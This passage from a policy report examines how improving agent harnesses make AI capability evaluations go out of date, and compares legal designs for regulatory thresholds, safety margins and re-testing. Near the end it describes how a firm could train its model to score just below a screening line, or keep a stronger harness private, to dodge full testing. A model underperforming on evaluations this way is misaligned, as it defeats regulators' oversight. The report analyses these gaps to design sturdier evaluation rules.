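A model's staleness is the same under all three rules because the recorded score cancels out. The rules differ in how large the gap already is on the test date. In the invented two-firm case, Firm A's model scores 52% in the reference harness and 71% with the best known elicitation. If a new harness raises its best score to 75%, staleness is 4 points under both rules, but the total gap is 4 points under the strongest-elicitation rule and 23 under the reference-harness rule.

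Each new harness adds to the set of known ones, so a model's best score can rise but not fall. A clearance can therefore become wrong over time, but a correct restriction stays correct because a model that could reach the threshold last year can still reach it. This assumes the budget is set in tokens, since a dollar budget buys more as prices fall.

### What goes out of date under each rule

A reference harness underestimates new models by more each year. Suppose the regulator froze it in 2026, when a typical new model scored 5 points below its best. By 2028, other harnesses have improved and new models depend on features the frozen one lacks, so the shortfall is 15 points, even for a model that is only a week old. The regulator can fix this by replacing the harness, but METR's change of test in 2026 showed that a new version also changes old models' results.

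Under the strongest-elicitation rule, each test uses the best harnesses known at the time, so the test is up to date for every new model. Past results still go out of date, because each reflects only the harnesses known when the model was tested. This can be unfair to firms that test late. If two equally able models are tested in January and December, the first might score 58% and the second 61% because of a harness published in June, and the regulator would restrict only the second. Firms would therefore have good reason to test early and then resist a re-test.

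A test result from the developer's own product goes out of date when the product changes. An update can immediately raise or lower the score, so the date of the last update matters more than the age of the test. If the developer never changes the product, the result will still describe it fairly years later, however much outsiders' harnesses improve.

### Better harnesses and newer models

Scores on public leaderboards rise quickly, but much of the rise comes from new models and doesn't affect verdicts on old ones. Suppose the best score on a test is 55% in January and 75% in December, when a new model in a new harness takes the lead. Someone runs January's model in the new harness and gets 59%. Of the 20-point rise, 4 points come from the harness and 16 from the new model. Only the 4 points matter for the verdict on January's model. If the threshold is 60%, that model still scores below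 it, and its clearance is still correct.

*Frontier Lag* measured how far published research trails the newest models. From 112,303 candidate records, the audit identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and it ranked the models on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, which is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by about 4 points a year. (Among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, the median lag was only 3.5 points, so the audit's estimated dates may account for some of the larger figure.)

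A regulator who judged the state of AI from published papers would therefore be well behind. But the lag doesn't make any paper's score wrong for the model it tested, so it isn't a reason to treat an old verdict on that model as out of date.

Improvements in harnesses are easy to confuse with improvements in models. In an illustration, *Frontier Lag* estimates that a model keeps 53% of its performance in a weaker harness, but it notes that this comparison also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To measure how out of date a harness is, a regulator has to run the same model version in the old harness and the new one.

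### Early estimates of the pace

In March 2024, METR reported on a year of trying to improve GPT-4's performance. It tested the model on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. In METR's simplest harness, OpenAI's further training raised the score from 5% for the raw version of GPT-4 to 30% for the version released in June 2023.

METR then ran the June version in three increasingly elaborate harnesses. METR first improved the message format, then added tools for editing files and browsing the web, and finally added a second model, trained on human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Roughly a year's work raised the score by 8 points, to 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

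If a law treats a further-trained version as a new model that needs its own test, only those 8 points count as the original test going out of date. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent work. But METR had tried a limited set of techniques without full access to the model, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness, so a regulator can't assume that each new harness is better.

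*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. It also reports that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 5-fold increase takes 1.2 years and a 20-fold increase 2.2 years. The improvements counted include fine-tuning, which changes the model, so the figures are probably too high for the harness alone.

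*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger harness effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the study's simple harness, which had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use that model. Such public harnesses typically used more compute, or prompts written for that benchmark, with separate steps for finding the bug, writing a test and retrying.

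That 29-point difference shows how much a simple test can miss on the first day. It isn't staleness either, because both harnesses existed when the study appeared. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents would reach 90% on the benchmark around March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 with their simple harness, so a good harness was worth about 22 months of new models. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it was worth only six months, probably because people had put far less effort into harnesses for those tasks.

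The forecasts had wide margins of error. Newer models have since largely closed the gap on SWE-bench Verified, where Liu and Han found in 2026 that a minimal harness matched Claude Code on average.

### Compaction and automatic optimisation

Context compaction shows how a frozen harness can fall behind. The harness that Pimpale and colleagues used deleted the oldest messages, except the instructions, when a long run filled the model's context. A harness with compaction instead replaces the old messages with a shorter version that keeps what the task still needs, such as the files the agent changed and the remaining steps.

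Compaction improved GPT-5.5's results in OpenAI's hacking exercises. If a regulator had frozen a message-deleting harness in early 2025 and used it to test GPT-5.5 a year later, it would have mistaken some of the effects of lost information for lack of ability. Compaction probably matters less for older verdicts, because a weak model often fails before filling its context.

Until recently, people had to find such improvements by hand. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a coding agent that reads the code, scores and run records of earlier harnesses and writes new ones for a fixed model. Its developers think this became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents improved greatly. If so, such improvements may now come faster than METR measured in 2024.

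Ursekar and colleagues tested this directly by giving five successive GPT releases the same job, which was to improve a simple harness for office-document tasks. The model inside the harness never changed. Its starting score was 34.1%, and the share of the remaining room that each release gained rose steadily from 0.03 to 0.49. In percentage points, the gains were:

- oldest release: 0.03 × (100 − 34.1) ≈ 2 points, for a score of 36%
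- newest release: 0.49 × (100 − 34.1) ≈ 32 points, for a score of 66%

If the threshold were 60%, a clearance that was correct when only the oldest release existed would be wrong by the time the newest came out. A new model can therefore make the verdict on an old model wrong by writing a better harness for it.

But these gains also started from an untuned harness, and they varied widely. Across five Claude Opus releases, the gain ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 and did not rise steadily. On web research, where the starting score was 46%, GPT-5.6 Sol working in Codex added less than 2 points. Mature harnesses seem to improve slowly, at least for software repair, judging by the earlier comparisons of old and new releases of Claude Code and Qwen Code.

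The original tester could have achieved some of the gains from automatic optimisation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compared automatic optimisation with simpler ways of using extra compute on command-line tasks, at similar budgets, and automatic optimisation did no better. A regulator who had used enough compute in the first test might have found much of the improvement then.

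Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by counting repeated attempts. They optimised a harness for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B on several tasks, including identifying which criminal charges apply in a legal case. On a single attempt, the new harness raised the legal score by 25 points. When a case counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, the gain was only 3 points, from 53% to 56%. The harness had mostly made the model more reliable on cases it could already sometimes solve.

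Verdicts under a law based on success over many attempts might therefore go out of date more slowly, but the law would also restrict more models from the start.

However, retries can't make up for every fault in a harness. In one question from Kim and colleagues, the agent had to identify a film and then find its producer. The basic harness sent nearly the same search twice, so the agent never saw the producer's page in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, and the agent answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, optimised harnesses raised the share solved at least once in 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%. Those tasks are closer to what an autonomy test would contain than the legal questions are.

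No single annual rate fits all this evidence. A few points a year seems reasonable for a well-developed harness on familiar work, while a weak harness could fall 30 points behind as soon as someone applies a good optimiser to it. The calculations below use METR's 8 points a year, mainly because few other figures come from a year of work on an unchanged model.

### A safety margin below the threshold

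With a safety margin δ, the regulator clears a model only if its recorded score is below θ − δ. The margin has to cover the expected rise in the best score before the next test, plus an allowance for chance:

δ = *r* × *T* + *e*

Here *r* is the rise in points per year, *T* is the number of years until the next test, and *e* is the allowance for measurement error. With 100 tasks and five runs, the run-to-run noise discussed earlier gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a score would fall more than 2.5 points too low only about 5% of the time. If *e* is set at 2.5, *r* is 8 and the next test is six months away, δ is 8 × 0.5 + 2.5 = 6.5 points. With a threshold of 60%, the regulator would then clear models below 53.5%, or below 49.5% if the next test were a year away.

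This is enough for the strongest-elicitation rule. Under the reference-harness rule, the margin must also cover the gap on the test date, and as the two-firm case showed, no single allowance for that gap suits every model. Under the product-harness rule, a margin can cover small product updates, but not a firm's decision to switch on a much stronger setting.

METR suggested a margin because the developer may improve its methods before the next evaluation, and so may outsiders, especially if they steal the weights. The problem of outsiders is hardest when the weights can be downloaded, because no one can recall them after a later test. *T* then has to cover the whole time people will use the model. Over three years the margin would be 8 × 3 + 2.5 = 26.5 points, and the regulator could clear only models scoring below 33.5%, so many harmless models would fail.

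A margin can also be measured in effort instead of points. The first version of Anthropic's policy on when to strengthen its safeguards (2023) counted a model as dangerous if it could do certain things immediately or with extra techniques, such as better harnesses and prompts, that cost less than 1% of what the model cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to consider what less than $1 million of further work could achieve. This suits expensive models well, since someone may well spend that much on them, but the regulator still has to do the work or guess its result.

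In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer the old policy called for. It couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests had also left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. In a comment on the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee wrote that the tests had significantly under-elicited the models, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds for the risk to be low. That defence is reasonable while scores are far from the threshold, but it gets weaker with each new model.

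### When a margin restricts too much

A regulator could set the margin from its own records. It would keep a set of older models, run them in the best new harnesses every six months, and note how far each model's best score had risen. The average rise would be a poor guide, because a few models gain far more than the rest. In an invented example, 60% of models gain nothing in six months, 30% gain 4 percentage points and 10% gain 10. The regulator tests 100 new models against a threshold of 60%, and ten models score at each whole percentage from 50% to 59%.

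| Safety margin | Models restricted at once | Of these, models that would not have reached 60% | Cleared models that later reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 4 points | 40 | 24 | 6 |
| 10 points | 100 | 78 | 0 |

The first 4 points of margin prevent 16 false clearances and cause 24 needless restrictions, or 1.5 needless restrictions for each false clearance prevented. The next 6 points prevent 6 more false clearances and cause 54 more needless restrictions, or 9 for each one prevented. Adding those 6 points is justified only if a false clearance does at least nine times as much harm as a needless restriction. That might be true of a model whose weights anyone can download, but it seems unlikely for one that the firm can withdraw in an afternoon.

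Real data would be much sparser than this. With 20 archived models, the top 5% is a single model, and one odd result could move the margin by several points. Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones now that AI systems can improve harnesses themselves. A regulator should therefore recalculate the margin often. It should also publish the data behind it, because adding a margin has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and firms will want to know why their effective threshold changed.

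### A fixed re-test interval

Retesting at a fixed interval limits how long a false clearance can last, but not how wrong it can be. If someone publishes a harness one week after the test that raises the score by 10 points, the clearance will stay in place for nearly six more months under a six-month interval.

Short intervals are expensive. A regulator with 40 cleared models and a six-month interval would run 80 tests a year. At the earlier estimate of $50,000 in tokens for ten harnesses, that comes to $4 million, before paying any staff. The regulator could save much of this by making the interval depend on the score:

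*T* = (θ − *R* − *e*) / *r*

With the same figures as before, a model at 55% would need retesting after about four months, one at 40% after just over two years, and one at 20% after nearly five. It would be sensible to cap the interval at a year or two, because nobody can forecast *r* five years ahead.

Anthropic's policy shows how such a schedule has worked in practice. The 2023 version required an evaluation every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. It also required one whenever effective compute, a measure of training that allows for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it said the delay had made the tests better. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. *Anthropic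 rewrote its RSP* objected that the new policy promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of a model once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompts and harnesses, had accumulated. The company measured this in calendar time because it had no metric for the size of the improvements. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements" and include informal forecasts of how far results would improve before the next round. The policy therefore required a margin for improvement between assessments but did not set its size.

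Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July requires a risk report every three to six months covering all of the company's publicly deployed models. Anthropic must also produce extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The reporting interval is no longer than the old testing interval, but the timing rules have dropped better elicitation of an existing model as a trigger. Anthropic may still repeat old tests with new harnesses for these reports, but a statute that copied the timing rules would leave that choice to the firm.

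### Re-testing after a new technique

A regulator could instead re-test when a new technique appears. This avoids waiting months after a sudden improvement, but developers release new harnesses so often that re-testing every model after each one would be impractical. Heim and Koessler similarly think regulators can't practically re-measure training compute after every round of fine-tuning.

The archived models could supply the metric that Anthropic lacked. Suppose the regulator keeps five of them. It runs each promising new harness on 100 tasks, five times per model, and compares the results with those from each model's previous best harness. For one model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be chance. When the difference is averaged over all five models, the standard error falls to just under 1 point. An average gain of 3 points would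 then be good evidence that the technique works, and the regulator could use it as its trigger.

It would then re-test only the models that the technique might push over the threshold. If the largest gain among the archived models was 6 points, adding 2.5 for measurement error gives 8.5, so every cleared model above 51.5% would need a new test. Using the largest gain is safer than the average because a change that barely helps one model can double another's score, as in the harness comparisons.

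The archived models must attempt the same kind of tasks as the legal test, because a harness's gains may not carry over to other tasks. Kim and colleagues took a harness optimised on three sets of classification tasks and tried it on three new sets. With 64 attempts allowed, it scored 6 to 11 points lower than the basic harness on all three new sets. A large gain on another benchmark is therefore a reason to try a harness on the archived models before deciding whether to re-test forty firms' products.

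Techniques that firms keep secret would never set off this trigger. To cover them, the regulator would still need either a calendar deadline or a rule requiring firms to report any method that raises a cleared model's score by more than a set amount.

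## Rules that combine the three

A legislature could use a fixed harness for cheap, repeatable results and add a limited search for better harnesses to catch models whose abilities the fixed one underestimates. The EU's Code of Practice already combines state-of-the-art elicitation with tests in the expected product, and several testing organisations mix fixed and open methods in other ways. The four legal designs below are this report's own. They borrow from existing practice but add the thresholds, deadlines and burdens of proof that a law would need.

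Adding a third invented firm, Firm F, to the two-firm example shows the downside of an overly strict rule. Firm F's model stays below the 60% threshold in every known harness.

| Score in % (invented) | Reference harness | Firm's own product | Best known elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's model | 52 | 66 | 71 |
| Firm B's model | 63 | 58 | 64 |
| Firm F's model | 51 | 53 | 54 |

If the law covers whatever people can do with a model, a correct test restricts Firms A and B and clears Firm F.

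### Why a flat 10-point margin isn't enough

The simplest correction is to add 10 points to every reference score. Firm A's model then gets 62%, Firm B's 73% and Firm F's 61%, so the regulator restricts all three. This corrects the false clearance of Firm A and leaves Firm B's verdict unchanged, but it falsely restricts Firm F, whose model can't score above 54%.

No margin can properly separate Firm A from Firm F, because their reference scores are 1 point apart while their best scores are 17 points apart.

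A real gap can also be much larger than 10 points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in an adapter that used OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. With a threshold of 75%, a 10-point margin would raise the standard score to only 72.7%, and the regulator would clear a model that can solve nearly the whole test. Allowing for future improvements in harnesses would require a still larger margin.

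### A registered set of harnesses

OpenAI's fixed set of standard harnesses, meant for comparing models, could also serve a legal threshold. (The company thinks that building a harness for each task and system would be ideal for maximum elicitation but is currently impractical.) Each year, before any testing, the regulator would register three general harnesses. Every model would attempt the tasks in all three and in its developer's own product. If *K* is this set of four, the regulator restricts the model when

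max over *K* of *s*(*m*, *h*, *b*) ≥ θ

The regulator bears the burden of proving that the model reached the threshold in a registered harness. The firm doesn't have to prove that the model would fall short of it in every other harness. Firms can object to the list of registered harnesses only before testing starts, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

If the two other general harnesses do no better than the reference harness, Firm A's model scores 66%, Firm B's 63% and Firm F's 53%, and all three verdicts are correct. Without the developer's product in the set, the regulator would wrongly clear Firm A.

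*Harness-Bench* gives an idea of how much a registered set would recover. Yao and colleagues compared choosing one of seven harnesses for all ten models with choosing one separately for each model. They made the choices using some of the tasks and scored them on the rest, keeping tasks that shared a grading template on the same side of the split. Choosing a harness per model raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points but barely changed the average partial-credit score, which moved by at most 0.14 points in either direction.

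That comparison assumes the single shared harness is a good one. The next table uses the study's full results to show the scores for other choices of harness. For each set of harnesses, it takes each model's best result and averages these over the ten models.

| Harnesses in the set | Tasks fully completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Codex | 24.5 |
| OpenCode (the best single harness) | 27.7 |
| OpenCode and OpenClaw | 29.6 |
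| OpenCode, OpenClaw and Goose | 30.2 |
| All seven | 30.6 |

Three harnesses provide about 85% of the gain over OpenCode that all seven provide, so a registered set can be small. These figures are slightly too high because each model's best harness was chosen using the same tasks that produced its score.

The gain also varies between firms. Kimi K3 gets its best result in OpenCode, while OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models each score 5 to 6 points below their best there. A law that used only OpenCode would therefore be more lenient to OpenAI than to Kimi's developer. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of this difference may be chance. For most models, a registered set adds a few points, but its main value is protection against a very bad match, such as Qwen3.8 in Goose.

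Taking the highest of four scores also makes false restrictions more likely. If a model's true score is 58% in all four harnesses, its chance of wrongly reaching 60% rises from the earlier 9% (with 100 tasks and five runs) to 32%. The regulator should therefore repeat the test in the harness that gave the highest score and count only the new score, which reduces the chance of a false restriction to about 3%.

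The harnesses in the set also have to differ meaningfully. Zhang and colleagues count a difference as meaningful only if it is expected to affect how the agent keeps information, makes progress or recovers from errors, as a new way of compressing context might. They concede that there is no standard measure of how much two harnesses differ. A regulator would have to rely on trials with older models and would still miss any harness outside the set.

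### A reference minimum with open challenge

Under this design, a challenge can raise a model's reference score but not lower it. The regulator tests the model in the reference harness and restricts it if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise the regulator clears it provisionally, and the firm, the regulator or any outsider may submit a harness in which they believe the model will do better. The regulator runs the submitted harness with the official budget on tasks the challenger hasn't seen.

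The burden of proof falls on the challenger, who has to produce a working harness. If the harness succeeds, the firm can try to show that the result came from cheating or from the harness doing the model's work.

In the example, the regulator restricts Firm B immediately and clears Firm A at 52%. Any customer could then submit Firm A's own product, which scores 66%. Firm F faces little risk from such a submission, because no known harness gets its model above 54%.

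ARC Prize runs a voluntary version of this. Anyone can post a result on its community leaderboard, and it may select exceptional open-source entries for verification on hidden tasks. The entrant must supply a program that runs without manual help in under 12 hours. ARC Prize reviews the code and reimburses up to $2,500 for a verified high score. Its $10,000 limit on running costs would be too low for some legal challenges, since the reported costs for GPT-6 Astra ranged from about $17,000 to $50,000. A regulator also couldn't leave the choice of entries to a board's discretion, but it could accept any challenge that reaches the threshold on public practice tasks and charge a deposit, refundable if the challenge succeeds.

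OpenAI has already challenged ARC Prize's standard harness with a better result. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now reports results with such features separately from the standard ones.

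Unlike OpenAI, however, a firm facing restriction would not want a higher score, so the challenges would have to come from the regulator, researchers or rivals, who would gain from restrictions on a competitor. Researchers would probably need more than their costs back, so a statute might offer a reward.

Hidden tasks are essential here too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. NIST recommends that evaluators review transcripts for cheating and standardise what agents may do on each benchmark. Both would be useful, since a challenger and a firm could easily disagree about whether using a code interpreter or web search is fair.

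Allowing more challenges raises the chance that one succeeds by error. If a model's true score is 58% in each of ten submitted harnesses, the chance that at least one wrongly reaches the 60% threshold is about 60%. If each successful challenge also has to pass a second set of runs, the chance falls to about 8%.

A successful challenge shows that a model can reach the threshold, but not that it is better than a rival's model. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A regulator should therefore publish the reference score and the challenge score separately.

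This design is slow to correct errors, because a false clearance stands until someone with enough skill and motivation disproves it. A firm can also never be sure that a correct clearance is final.

### Two-stage testing

A regulator could instead use the reference harness to decide which models need a thorough test. With a threshold of 60% and a screening line of 50%, the regulator would clear every model that scores below 50%, restrict every model that scores 60% or more, and test the models in between with full elicitation.

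In the example, the regulator restricts Firm B after screening. Firms A and F go to full elicitation, where their models score 71% and 54%, so the regulator restricts Firm A and clears Firm F. The verdicts match those under the strongest-elicitation rule, but fewer models need the expensive search. Suppose a regulator has 40 models, six of which score between 50% and 60% in screening. At the earlier estimates of $5,000 in tokens per harness and $50,000 for ten harnesses, two-stage testing costs $500,000, while a full search for every model costs $2 million.

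METR has proposed voluntary tests along these lines. METR (2024) describes the test in its example protocol for autonomy risks as a conservative early warning. If a model crosses the warning level, METR thinks the developer should often pause and develop more thorough tests before paying for expensive safeguards. METR considered a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely if a model's score corresponded to less than an hour of human work. Leading models now handle much longer tasks, so a law that copied this threshold would send all of them to a second, more thorough stage of testing.

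METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, reduces the work in the first stage even further. The developer runs ordinary benchmarks with deliberately low limits, which the template leaves for the developer to set. Crossing any one limit triggers intensive evaluation. If this first stage includes agent tests, METR still wants developers to try several harnesses and read transcripts for simple failures. A legal screening stage might likewise use two or three harnesses, so that a model doesn't pass just because it was poorly matched to one of them.

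When a result is near the threshold, the burden of proof could shift to the firm, so that uncertainty counts against it. Under METR's protocol, for example, if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, testers either repeat all the tasks until the interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. This standard is strict for a law that bans a product, but easier to defend for a law that only requires extra safeguards.

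METR also warns that developers who write new tests after a model crosses the warning level will face pressure to design them to produce the result they want. The statute should therefore fix the second stage's tasks, budget and stopping rule before screening begins.

This design does not protect against models with very large elicitation gaps. A screening line 10 points below the threshold clears the same models as a 10-point margin, so both would clear GPT-6 Astra if the threshold were 75%. Two-stage testing improves on the margin only for models that score above the line, such as Firm F's.

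Random checks would reduce this risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases with occasional deeper investigations to check that those tests are valid. (OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).) A regulator could similarly run full tests on a random sample of the models it cleared at screening. If 5% of those models could reach the threshold, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them.

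### Versioned harnesses with expiry dates

The regulator could also keep a single reference harness and replace it on a schedule. Suppose it issues a new version every January and each version expires after 18 months, so consecutive versions overlap for six months. New models have to be tested with the latest version. A clearance lasts until the version used to earn it expires, and the firm has to renew it during the overlap by passing the test with the new version.

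A hypothetical second version of the harness adds compaction and better tools. With it, Firm A's model scores 64%, Firm B's 62% and Firm F's 53%. Firm A loses its clearance when the first version expires, after being falsely cleared for up to 18 months. The rule for new models matters because a firm that could choose between versions during the overlap would choose the one that gave its model the lower score.

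A restriction shouldn't expire, even if Firm B's model scored only 59% in the new version of the harness, because people could still run the model in the old one. Each model would then be judged by its best score in any version. After a few years, the versions would amount to a registered set.

ARC Prize updates its tasks on a similar schedule, releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, partly because hidden tasks may gradually leak when it sends them to companies' servers. A regulator would do better to change the tasks and the harness at different times, since otherwise nobody could tell which one had changed a score.

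A regulator can add tasks without moving the threshold. In METR's 2024 protocol, testers group tasks by difficulty and give each group a fixed total weight, so adding tasks to a group shouldn't change a model's expected score. This weighting can't offset the effect of a new harness, but the regulator could publish archived models' scores on both the old and new harnesses during the overlap, so that firms can see the likely effect before they have to renew.

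Under this rule, the firm must renew its clearance, and the regulator must justify each new version. Firms lose some legal certainty because each clearance expires with the version it was granted under.

### A hidden harness and a small budget

Suppose Firm A sells only a plain product, in which its model scores 57%, but its own engineers use a private harness in which the model scores 71%. No public harness gets the model above 58%. Under the registered set, the regulator would clear the model unless the law also made firms register the harnesses they use internally. Open challenge would fail too, because outsiders can't submit a harness they have never seen, although an employee might if the law protected whistleblowers. With versioned harnesses, the regulator would catch the model only after Firm A's methods became public and the regulator adopted them.

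Two-stage testing does best if testers have a legal right to inspect internal tools. The model scores 52% in the reference harness, so it goes to full elicitation, where testers can ask for the harness in which it scores 71% or find a similar one themselves. But the firm could avoid full elicitation by training its model to score 48% in the reference harness, and then only a random check would catch it.

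A small firm, by contrast, may have nothing to hide but can't afford a long test. The table uses the same token prices as before and excludes staff costs.

| Design | Model scoring 20% in the reference harness | Model scoring 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Registered set of four | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reference minimum with open challenge | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Two-stage testing | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Yearly versions | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year |

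Two-stage testing is cheap for a weak model but expensive for Firm F, which has to pay for a full search even though its model turns out to be below the threshold. That search could cost far more than $55,000, because METR planned its 2024 protocol for a budget of a few million dollars. Public funding for the second stage would remove most of this burden. Open challenge could also become expensive for a small firm, because a large rival could submit one harness after another and force it to pay lawyers and engineers to answer each of them. The deposit would have to be high enough to discourage this without keeping out independent researchers.

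A regulator could also screen models in the reference harness and use the registered set as the second stage. Firm F would pay $20,000 instead of $55,000, and a firm whose model scored 20% would still pay only $5,000. But the regulator would again miss Firm A's 71% harness, unless the law required the firm to register it.
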